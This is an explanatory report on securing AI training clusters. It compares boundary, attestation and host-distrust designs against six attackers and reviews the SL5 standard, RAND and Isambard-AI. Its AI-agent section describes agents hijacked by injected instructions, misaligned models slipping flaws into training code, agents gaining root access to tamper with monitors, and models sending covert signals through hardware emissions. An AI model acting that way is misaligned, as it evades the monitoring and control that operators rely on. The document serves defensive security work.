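Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, had supported the US government's call for a faster transition.

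How quickly a cluster can switch to a new signature method depends largely on its hardware. Issuing new certificates is routine, but changing the method used for secure boot may require new firmware. Some chips have the old method, or the manufacturer's public key, permanently built in, so the operator has to replace the device. In the 2,000-node example, all 22,000 devices with certificates might need to be updated or replaced, and some updates would have to wait for suppliers. Each firmware update would also need new approved measurements.

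Traffic encryption may be easier to keep, because the post-quantum standards replace the methods computers use to sign messages and agree on keys, not the ciphers network cards use to encrypt each packet.

An enclave's guards and locked doors don't depend on cryptography. The enclave still needs cryptography to sign code, log staff in and protect links between sites, but it can have far fewer devices to update.

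This replacement is unlikely to be the last. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack was found with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and affected no systems in use. Still, anyone buying thousands of nodes has a strong reason to choose devices whose algorithms they can update.

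### Which costs grow with the cluster

| Work | Design | When the cost falls | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up certificate and attestation services | Per-node | Mostly once | Kinds of device |
| Renewing certificates | Per-node | Continually | Number of devices |
| Approving firmware | Per-node | At each update | Kinds of device |
| Re-admitting repaired nodes | Per-node | After each repair | Number of nodes |
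| Recovering from false rejections | Per-node | Throughout a run | Number of nodes, twice over |
| Building the boundary | Enclave | Mostly once per site | Number of sites and exits |
| Reviewing and signing code | Enclave | At each change | Number of changes |
| Vetting staff and covering shifts | Enclave | Continually | Number of people and sites |
| Replacing cryptography | Both | Rarely, but more than once | Number and kinds of device |

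Losses from false rejections grow the fastest as a cluster gets larger. A cluster with five times as many nodes has five times as many false rejections, and each one stops five times as many machines, so it wastes twenty-five times as much computing, or five times as large a share of its capacity. Restarting only part of the cluster weakens this effect, so it is one of the more useful things an operator can do before tightening the checks.

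The cost of running the enclave depends more on how people work than on the number of nodes. A long pretraining run with settled code needs few imports and few visitors, and doubling the number of nodes may add little to either. The same boundary would be very expensive to run around a research cluster where hundreds of engineers change their code every day, even if the cluster were small.

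## Which attackers each design stops

The six attackers below range from a thief with an engineer's login to an AI agent already at work in the cluster. The comparison uses three designs, each of which includes everything in the one before it:

- **Boundary only.** The cluster has multi-factor login, reviewed imports and a hardware cap of 1 megabit a second on outgoing data. At that rate, the 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples takes 185 days to leave. Machines inside trust one another.
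- **Admission and confinement.** Nodes must also prove what software they booted, and switches or separately managed network cards limit what each node can reach.
- **Distrust of hosts.** Nodes also encrypt their traffic and keep the weights inside TEEs, so that someone who controls a node's operating system can't read them.

### An engineer's stolen login

Multi-factor authentication stops a thief who has only a password, but it may not stop one who has taken over an engineer's laptop and waits for the engineer to log in. That thief begins with all the engineer's rights, which might include starting jobs, reading code and opening checkpoints.

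With only a boundary, the thief can try every machine inside it. The cap keeps most of the weights in the building, but the thief could still take the company's source code within minutes. Confinement helps a lot, because most engineers need only a small part of the cluster and the network can block access to the rest. Admission checks add almost nothing, since the thief is using approved machines.

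TEEs help only if a login isn't enough to run new code beside the weights. Otherwise, a thief with a login could submit a job that runs inside the TEE, reads the weights and writes them somewhere else. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding in the enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights. All code must pass testing and be signed before it enters.

Their draft also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, including at least one custodian with the highest level of vetting. One way to enforce this is to split a cryptographic key. In the simplest method, one person holds a random string A, and the other holds

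B = K ⊕ A

K is the key, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If K is 0110 and A is 1010, then B = K ⊕ A = 1100. A ⊕ B gives K again, but neither A nor B alone reveals anything about K, so a thief with one custodian's share would still need the other.

Under all three designs, the thief can still read whatever the engineer may read and spoil the engineer's own experiments.

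### Malicious code in a training dependency

Training software depends on many packages that outsiders write. A training job imports a malicious package the same way as any other and runs it on every node with the job's permissions. The package can therefore read the weights on those nodes and alter the gradients without breaking into anything.

Confinement keeps a malicious package away from other jobs and the management network, and the cap slows any theft, but neither prevents the package from sabotaging its own run. Admission checks don't help if the package is part of the approved software image. A TEE may make things worse, since the malicious code runs inside it alongside the weights, where the security team can't inspect the memory.

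Thiergart and colleagues require signatures on all code that runs on the accelerators, down to the small programs for individual operations. They also want to prevent a compromised host from running approved operations in an unapproved order that leaks data. The accelerator's firmware could check the order, or engineers could combine the operations into larger programs and verify those. These measures are good defences against a compromised host but do much less against a malicious package that somebody has already signed.

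The company therefore has to find the problem before signing. Thiergart and colleagues want external data, including code, held in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening. They warn that it may contain material designed to fool an AI reviewer, and that detecting such material reliably is an unsolved research problem. It would be sensible for people to review at least the packages that run beside the weights. The draft standard limits the number of these packages by allowing only the minimum necessary software into the enclaves that hold the weights and requiring unreviewed experiments to run elsewhere.

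### A compromised management plane

Administrators control each server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small independent computer. An attacker who takes over a BMC has the same control.

BMCs have a poor security record. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software from American Megatrends (AMI), that gave attackers full administrative control without a password. According to SecurityWeek, AMI's controllers are in millions of devices, including some made by NVIDIA, but Eclypsium had confirmed this flaw only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue (Eclypsium, *A Historic First*).

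NVIDIA's security researchers also found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's firmware and developed nine working exploits, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. From the BMC, they reached the server's operating system without a login for it, and they confirmed that they could disable secure boot.

These flaws are very dangerous in a cluster that relies only on its boundary. If the BMCs share a network, an attacker may be able to move from one to the next. Eclypsium warns that an attacker could keep thousands of servers restarting until staff went to the machines in person.

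Admission checks can catch some of this. Turning off secure boot changes the boot measurements, so the node should fail its next check unless someone has approved the new values. Altered firmware on the BMC itself is harder to catch. In January 2025, the server maker Supermicro addressed a flaw found by NVIDIA's researchers that let an attacker install malicious BMC firmware. Binarly (2025), a security company, then found a way around the fix, as well as a similar flaw that bypassed the BMC's root of trust, the hardware feature meant to guarantee genuine firmware. Supermicro confirmed that a specially made firmware image could pass verification. Ivanov (2026) was still writing about these "sticky" bugs in *Have you patched?* a year after the original disclosure.

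The problem goes well beyond two suppliers. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reported 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors of remote management equipment. In a sample of 130,448 such devices on companies' internal networks, previously known problems left 8.3 per cent open to an attacker with no credential, and the new findings raised that to 29.2 per cent. A training cluster could be much more or much less exposed than this average, because its nodes often have the same BMC and could all share a flaw or all lack it.

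Confinement can stop an attack that begins on one BMC from spreading. Moore recommends putting each device on its own network segment where possible. In a 2,000-node cluster, this would prevent a compromised BMC from directly reaching the other 1,999. Moore also recommends disabling the channel that lets a server's operating system give its BMC commands without a password. Otherwise, an intruder with root access to a training node could use its BMC to enter the management network.

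An attacker who takes over the central management system can switch off both admission and confinement if that system holds the golden values and decides which nodes can communicate. Separate administrators should control the golden values, and commands that affect the whole cluster should need two people's approval.

TEEs protect the weights best in this case, provided the attacker doesn't also control the key broker. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker controls the whole host. Operators should test how well the accelerators are separated from the BMC. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes a flaw in several recent NVIDIA systems, including the GB300, that could let an administrator of the server's BMC gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller. Even if the weights stay secret, the attacker can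 stop the run by turning off the servers.

### A data-centre operator with physical access

The egress cap doesn't stop a technician who can carry a drive out of the building. A 2-terabyte checkpoint fits on one drive, so the company has to encrypt its checkpoints and keep the keys elsewhere. Admission and confinement can prevent a technician from connecting an unknown server to the fabric, but they help less if the technician tampers with a server already allowed to join.

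A host processor with a TEE encrypts the protected data in its memory, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access could defeat this protection on recent Intel and AMD servers. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the encrypted traffic. Previous work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

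The encryption's weakness is that it is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted result. For example, if "yes" in one place always appears as 7F, an observer who learns what one 7F means can recognise every later "yes" there without breaking the encryption.

Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to obtain an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was up to date, which let them sign false reports that appeared to come from a genuine TEE. The attack also required control of the server's operating system, which a data-centre operator might well have.

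The researchers defeated GPU attestation without breaking into the GPU. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as if it came from their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without TEE protection. If a training cluster's key broker relied on the same kind of evidence, it could release the key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

The manufacturers don't plan to fix this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, but maintains that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already worked on an older generation of Intel servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out a mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel told Chuang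 and colleagues that a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions, could not alter the memory encryption, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable.

An operator can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from processors in known, secure locations. A company that owns its cluster can do this fairly easily, since 2,000 nodes with two processors each need a list of only 4,000 entries. The list would block a report signed with a key from a processor bought second-hand, but not one signed with a key that a technician extracted from a processor on the list.

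Even the design that trusts its hosts least depends on physical security. Thiergart and colleagues require two people with the highest level of vetting to be present at all times in areas that hold sensitive systems. Everyone else, including suppliers' staff, needs an escort. Their draft also calls for accelerators to have tamper protection and to authenticate one another without relying on the host. Current products do not meet these requirements. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still relied on a TEE in the host processor, and that commercial designs excluded physical attacks from their threat models.

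### An insider entitled to sign code

An employee who can sign code can sign a malicious program as official code. Once the program's measurements are on the approved list, the nodes that run it will pass their admission checks, the key broker will release the weights to it, and encrypted links will carry whatever it sends. Confinement and the egress cap still limit where the program can send data, but within its own job it can read the weights and sabotage the run.

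The obvious defence is to require two signatures. Suppose that 20 employees can sign code and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to sign something malicious. If one signature is enough, the chance that the company has at least one such employee is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If the company requires two signatures, the attack needs at least two such employees, and the chance of that is

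1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

The two would also have to find each other. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, in a discussion of this control that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce.

If the second person signs without reading the code, the risk returns to 18 per cent, because a dishonest engineer can rely on a busy colleague to approve the program. The reviewer also needs to check that the program being signed was built from the code under review, for instance by building it separately and comparing the results.

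Two-person approval is slow when a run has stopped and only one of the signers is awake, so companies will be tempted to allow emergency exceptions, which an insider could exploit. Better vetting would mean fewer dishonest signers, but Thiergart and colleagues think private companies may need government help to vet people well enough to keep out the most capable states.

### An AI agent working against its instructions

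An AI agent may start jobs, edit code and analyse results using an engineer's credentials. *Attestation is All You Need* studies attacks that hijack such an agent through instructions hidden in a file or a tool's output. The hijacked agent still has a genuine identity and legitimate access, so it passes checks on both.

In a cluster protected only at its boundary, the agent can reach whatever the engineer can, and often much more. Confinement can restrict it to one task, but only if the operator gives it narrower rights than its user has. On a typical supercomputer, an agent working on one project inherits access to all of its user's other projects. A TEE can protect the weights from an agent that takes over the host, but not from an agent whose assigned work already runs inside the TEE.

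The paper proposes checking behaviour as well as identity. Its system, AEGIS, works as follows:

1. Each agent gets a profile that lists the files, tools and network destinations its task requires, with limits on how much data it may move. AEGIS ties the profile to the agent's job number.
2. A monitor in the node's operating system records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it runs.
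3. Every second, the node sends a signed record to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the record with the profile. It also looks for agents working together, such as one that writes a file for another to read and send out.
5. If an agent breaks its rules, the job scheduler can slow it down, cut off its access to shared storage, suspend it or end the job and revoke its credentials.

AEGIS detected each of the four kinds of attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay mainly reflects the test setup, since each attack began halfway between two reports. In a separate simulated comparison, conventional data-leak monitoring, file auditing and strict sandboxing each detected only two of the four.

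In half a second, an agent could move 25 gigabytes through a 400-gigabit port, but only about 62 kilobytes through an exit capped at 1 megabit a second. Behaviour checks therefore work much better alongside an egress cap. Even with a cap, a 32-byte encryption key could get out. In the tests, between 50 and 519 bytes left before AEGIS detected the attack.

The system raised no false alarms during 42 harmless actions, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, a system with a false-alarm rate of nearly 7 per cent would still raise no alarms in 42 harmless actions about one time in twenty. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions a day would cause about 70 false alarms daily.

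AEGIS also relies on the integrity of the node's operating system, the monitor and the scheduler. An agent that gained root access, as OpenAI's agents did in July, could interfere with the monitoring. The measurements come from a single node without a training cluster's network fabric. The monitor tracks requests to the operating system, so it would probably miss RDMA transfers, which bypass the operating system.

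A profile can restrict a model that pursues its own aims as well as one that an outsider has hijacked. But a model with permission to write training code could add a subtle flaw without opening a forbidden file or making an unusual connection. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as insider threats. Their draft has no measures specifically for them yet, but it does keep AI-run experiments in confined environments, away from the most sensitive weights.

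Someone other than the agent therefore has to review its code before that code runs beside the weights. A second copy of the same model is a poor reviewer because it may overlook the same flaw or share the same aim.

### Where people have to decide

None of the three designs can reliably stop a malicious dependency, a dishonest signer or an agent that writes harmful code as part of its assigned work. In each case, the harmful program can have all the right approvals. The main defence is code review, plus a second signature in the case of the dishonest signer. The designs can still limit how far the damage spreads.

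| Attacker | Boundary only | With admission and confinement | With distrust of hosts | Human check most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with an engineer's login | Slows theft of the weights; the thief can try every machine | Limits the thief to the engineer's own work | Protects the weights if the login can't run new code beside them | Two-person approval for access to the weights |
| Malicious dependency | Stops it only if import review finds it | Keeps it out of other jobs | Adds little, and may hide it | Code review |
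| Attacker in the management plane | May lose every node | Contains one BMC, but fails if the central system falls | Can keep the weights secret, but can't prevent a shutdown | Two-person approval for cluster-wide commands |
| Operator with physical access | The egress cap doesn't apply to stolen drives | Rejects unknown machines | Makes theft harder, but TEE.fail can defeat processor TEEs | Two people present, and escorts |
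| Insider who signs code | Slows theft, but not sabotage | Limits damage to the program's permitted connections | Treats the program as approved | Two signatures and code review |
| AI agent | Slows theft; the agent can try every machine | Limits it to its task if its rights are narrow | Helps if it takes over the host | Review of the code it writes |

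## Designs that combine a hard boundary with distrust inside it

The strictest published plan, a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, combines a hard boundary with distrust of the machines inside it. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research institute RAND defined in 2024. The draft is meant to withstand attacks comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

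The standard is mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could keep the model on a network that customers can't reach. A company that also wanted to sell access to the model would need a copy outside that network, and thieves would probably try to steal that copy instead.

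### An enclave inside an air gap

The outer part of the design, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks, but it can include offices and data centres in several cities. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in sequence, each from a different manufacturer, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Staff can run unreviewed code on confined machines in this network and experiment with less sensitive models.

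The most sensitive models stay in Weight Enclaves, which are smaller networks inside the SL5 Network. Any system that has to read the weights belongs in one, whether it trains the model, runs it or studies how it works. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Only tested and signed code may run inside, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

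The buildings follow rules adapted from those for US government rooms that hold classified intelligence, with no wireless devices and almost no windows. Racks that process the most sensitive models also need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding is partly to stop eavesdroppers, but Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could vary its hardware's emissions to send out secret messages.

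### Protection from the host

Even with a boundary this strict, more protection inside is useful because a cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone who takes over a server from copying the weights to a drive or corrupting the run. Thiergart and colleagues also want to stop attackers who tap the cables between accelerators or tamper with the chips.

They therefore want the weights to exist unencrypted only inside the accelerators. Data would pass through an accelerator like this:

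1. The accelerator proves its identity with a key built in during manufacture, and provides a signed record of the firmware it started with.
2. The sender checks both and sends the data encrypted.
3. The accelerator blocks the host from the memory it is about to use.
4. It decrypts the data and does the calculation.
5. It encrypts the result, and only then lets the host back in.

The accelerator must block the host before decrypting the data, or a compromised host could read it in between. The draft also requires encrypting the links between accelerators, because blocking the host wouldn't stop someone from tapping a link. Encryption alone wouldn't be enough, since the host could read the data at either end.

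Under this design, the host mostly handles encrypted data. An intruder who controls the host could stop the accelerators or destroy their output, but shouldn't be able to read the weights. The accelerators still rely on one another for correct gradients, since checking a peer's identity doesn't catch false ones.

The design also relies heavily on the chip maker. Firmware enforces the other protections, so anyone who stole the chip maker's signing key could turn them off. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. That should catch a protection that fails on every chip, but it would probably miss a few altered ones. If an attacker altered ten of 16,000 accelerators, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of them.

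### What current accelerators lack

No company can buy all of this yet. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the host processor's TEE to isolate their memory and verify their code, and that dependence is a serious weakness after the TEE.fail attack.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, current products also can't stop a compromised host from combining approved operations to leak data. For example, one operation might select a few numbers from a table and another return a short result to the host. The host could repeat the pair until it had read the whole table. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, doesn't rely on the host processor for security, and its firmware checks the order of operations. It is good evidence that such an accelerator is possible, but a company can't build a cluster with it because it is only a research design.

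Chip makers have to plan these features before they manufacture a chip, and developing them takes years. The task force wants companies to have the option of reaching Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues updated the web version of the standard, which has 43 controls, on 4 June 2026. Its *Security Architecture Overview* describes the same hardware gaps as the March draft, and its *Open Questions* still include whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach Level 5 unless something changes.

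Companies can start on the boundary sooner, because shielded rooms and encryption devices don't depend on a new generation of accelerators. A company that followed the draft today would have a very strong boundary but would have to trust the machines inside it more than intended.

### Training at more than one site

The rule that each enclave must fit in one facility conflicts with how some companies want to train. NIST gives the example of Microsoft, which connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre so they can train a model together in close to real time. This gets around the limits on power and cooling at any one site, but gives attackers long cables to target.

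Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether encryption can protect such links from the most capable states, even with several devices in a row. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 are another reason for caution.

If encryption isn't enough, sites would have to exchange gradients on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that reinforcement learning might work with one exchange a day. Two terabytes of gradients fit on one drive, so the delay is a much bigger problem than the amount of data. Sites that exchanged gradients at every 20-second training step would do so 4,320 times a day. With only one exchange, each site would have to train on its own for most of the day and then reconcile its results with those of the other sites.

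The rule has little downside if one facility can supply enough power for the largest run. Otherwise, the company has to accept a smaller run, a very different way of training, or a link whose traffic a state might be able to read. The June update still listed this question as open.

### RAND's data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes Level 5 facilities for the narrower task of running trained models. The design divides each facility into strict partitions. Some links between them are data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The protocols for exchanges between partitions are formally verified, meaning they are mathematically proven to meet their specifications.

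RAND argues that organisations could build these facilities now with proven technology, starting with detailed designs and prototypes. It accepts that their fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for many customers, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, made similar choices using a method from safety engineering. They began with the losses an AI data centre must prevent, and removed every step and feature the data centre could do without. Their slides describe a special-purpose system with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, which is largely what both sides of the dispute over training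 clusters propose.

Strict partitions work much better for running a finished model than for training one, mainly because copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. Two of Lablup's nodes together have about 3 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough for a 2-terabyte model and some working data. A site with 2,000 such nodes could run 1,000 unconnected copies. During training, the same nodes would have to combine their gradients at every step, so one compromised node could affect all the others.

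Answers also produce far less traffic than gradients. A conversation that produces 100 tokens a second sends out about 400 bytes a second. At that rate, it would take almost five years to send the 62 gigabytes of gradients that each accelerator sends in one step of the earlier trillion-parameter example. It is therefore practical for an operator to inspect, delay or limit answers, but not gradients.

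Diodes suit traffic made up of requests and answers, because requests could enter through one partition and answers could leave through another. An intruder in the first partition could not then pull data back through it. An all-reduce is a poor fit because each accelerator has to both send and receive, and adding a second diode in the opposite direction would just restore the two-way link.

The operator of a finished model can also check its weights against a known hash at any time. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no approved value to check them against. Formal verification is easier to justify for a finished model too, because a proof remains useful only while the software stays the same, and engineers often have to change training software in the middle of a run.

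Partitions help stop an attack from spreading, but they do little to make each copy of the model less attractive to a thief. In the example, every pair of nodes holds all the weights, so an intruder needs to break into only one pair and get the weights out of the facility. The facility also has to accept requests from users, some of whom may be hostile. NIST warns that attackers can use prompts to manipulate a model or collect enough of its answers to train an imitation.

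A facility of this kind protects a model only after training. If the model was trained on a poorly defended cluster, a thief could have copied it before it reached the facility.

### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs, uses zero trust mainly to control people's access. It serves researchers from many institutions, so its operators can't keep it behind an air gap. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, describe how a user logs in:

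1. The user runs a small program on a laptop, which submits the user's public key for signing.
2. An identity service asks the user to log in through a university or another approved provider.
3. The service checks which projects the user may work on.
4. A certificate authority signs the key, which produces a certificate that expires after a short time.
5. The certificate lets the user pass through a locked-down gateway to the supercomputer's login node.

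Short-lived certificates would make the thefts of 2020 harder to repeat, since a stolen certificate soon stops working. Each user also has a separate account for every project, so a hijacked AI agent on one project wouldn't automatically get access to the user's other projects, whereas on many supercomputers it would.

Administrators use separate accounts and log in with hardware keys. No account has full control of every service. An outside team can cut off a user, or close the whole gateway, without waiting for Isambard's staff. This work took less than six months, which suggests that strong controls on people are fairly quick to build, at least for a new system.

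Alam and colleagues explain that supercomputers typically rely on a trusted internal network for speed, and that the usual ways of isolating users with virtual machines don't readily suit Isambard's compute nodes. They encrypt the traffic for logins and permissions, but note that encryption has been slower to spread to supercomputers' high-speed networks and parallel file systems because of concerns about performance and function. In late 2024, encryption and separation between users at the system level were still "in progress".

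At that time, a compute node apparently had to trust the fabric, the shared storage and the other nodes in its job. The login certificates identified people, so they couldn't show whether a node's firmware was genuine. Isambard met several of NIST's zero trust tenets for its users, but probably not the tenet that all communication must be secured wherever it takes place.

Machines in a supercomputer designed around zero trust relied on one another more than machines in the air-gapped SL5 design would. That was reasonable for an open research system that handles only the lowest of Britain's three levels of classified government information, but it would be a poor model for a cluster that has to protect its weights from a foreign state.

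### Trusting the job

Another option is to make the training job the trusted unit. Nodes would have to prove themselves before joining a job, and could reach only what that job needed, but would trust one another while they worked on it. An operator could build this largely from existing parts:

1. Two people approve a signed description of the job, including its program and the storage it may use.
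2. The scheduler chooses the nodes. Each one restarts from approved software and attests.
3. Switches or separately managed network cards connect the nodes that pass to one another and to the job's storage. A key service gives them the job's encryption key.
4. The nodes exchange data through RDMA without a new access decision each time.
5. If a node leaves, the key changes. Its replacement must attest before it receives any weights.
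6. When the job ends, the operator clears the accelerators' memory, because data left behind could leak to the next job.

NIST recommends combining zero trust with hardware attestation. The job-based design gives the operator a reason to trust each node at the start and limits how far that trust extends.

How much it helps to limit trust to nodes in the same job depends on where attacks begin. Suppose a 2,000-node cluster has one main run on 1,600 nodes and 40 experiments on ten nodes each. If all the nodes trust one another, an intruder on any node can reach the other 1,999. If nodes trust only others in the same job, an intruder in an experiment can reach nine others, while one in the main run can reach 1,599.

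| Share of intrusions that begin in an experiment | Average nodes within reach, cluster trusted | Average nodes within reach, job trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,999 | 1,281 |
| 50% | 1,999 | 804 |
| 90% | 1,999 | 168 |

The top row assumes that every node is equally likely to be compromised. The bottom row may be more accurate for a research cluster, where engineers change experimental code every day and AI agents run some of it. The main run should be harder to attack because its code changes less often and more people review it.

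### Objections from both sides

Supporters of the enclave could reply that a frontier run often has a cluster to itself. If a single job fills all 2,000 nodes, a boundary around that job adds very little to the admission checks.

An operator can sometimes divide the work into smaller jobs. In reinforcement learning, the nodes that update the weights could form one job and the nodes that generate answers another. The machines that run code written by the model could be kept apart from both. OpenAI already isolates high-risk code in its research clusters. Updated weights would still have to go to the nodes that generate answers, but little more than text would need to come back. Even 100 million tokens would take up only about 400 megabytes, so a gateway could inspect all of it. This would help prevent sabotage more than theft, because the nodes that generate answers would still hold the full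 weights.

Pretraining is harder to divide because all the groups need to combine their gradients, so the objection is largely right for a pretraining run that fills the cluster.

The same side also complains that more checks mean more interruptions. Checking nodes only when they join avoids much of this problem. If the check wrongly rejects a healthy node, a spare can replace it before the run depends on it. The scheduler becomes more important, though, since anyone who controls it could admit a hostile node or connect two jobs. Staff who don't run the scheduler should therefore control the list of approved software and the signing of job descriptions.

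An attacker can compromise a node the day after it passes its check. Restarting every node from approved software once a week would remove an intruder present only in the running system. If each restart took 15 minutes, a 90-day run would lose about three hours, or 0.14 per cent of its time. All the nodes would have to restart together, since any that kept running could infect the others again. But some firmware attacks survive even a new operating system, and an attacker who got in through an unrepaired flaw could return the same way.

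Thiergart and colleagues call for verifying attestations continuously and keeping logs that reveal tampering. An operator could add this to a job-based design without requiring a new decision on every RDMA transfer. The operator would still need a way to respond to a failed check without stopping thousands of healthy machines.

The hardest objection to answer is that the training job itself contains the most valuable assets. A compromised node in the main run could still copy weights or submit false gradients, so the operator would also need trusted execution environments (TEEs) and separate checks on the arithmetic.

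Job-level trust therefore suits a company mainly worried about stolen logins, careless agents and compromised experiments. It is much less suitable for one that expects a state to tamper with its servers, because a forged attestation could get a hostile node into the main run, where every other node would trust it.
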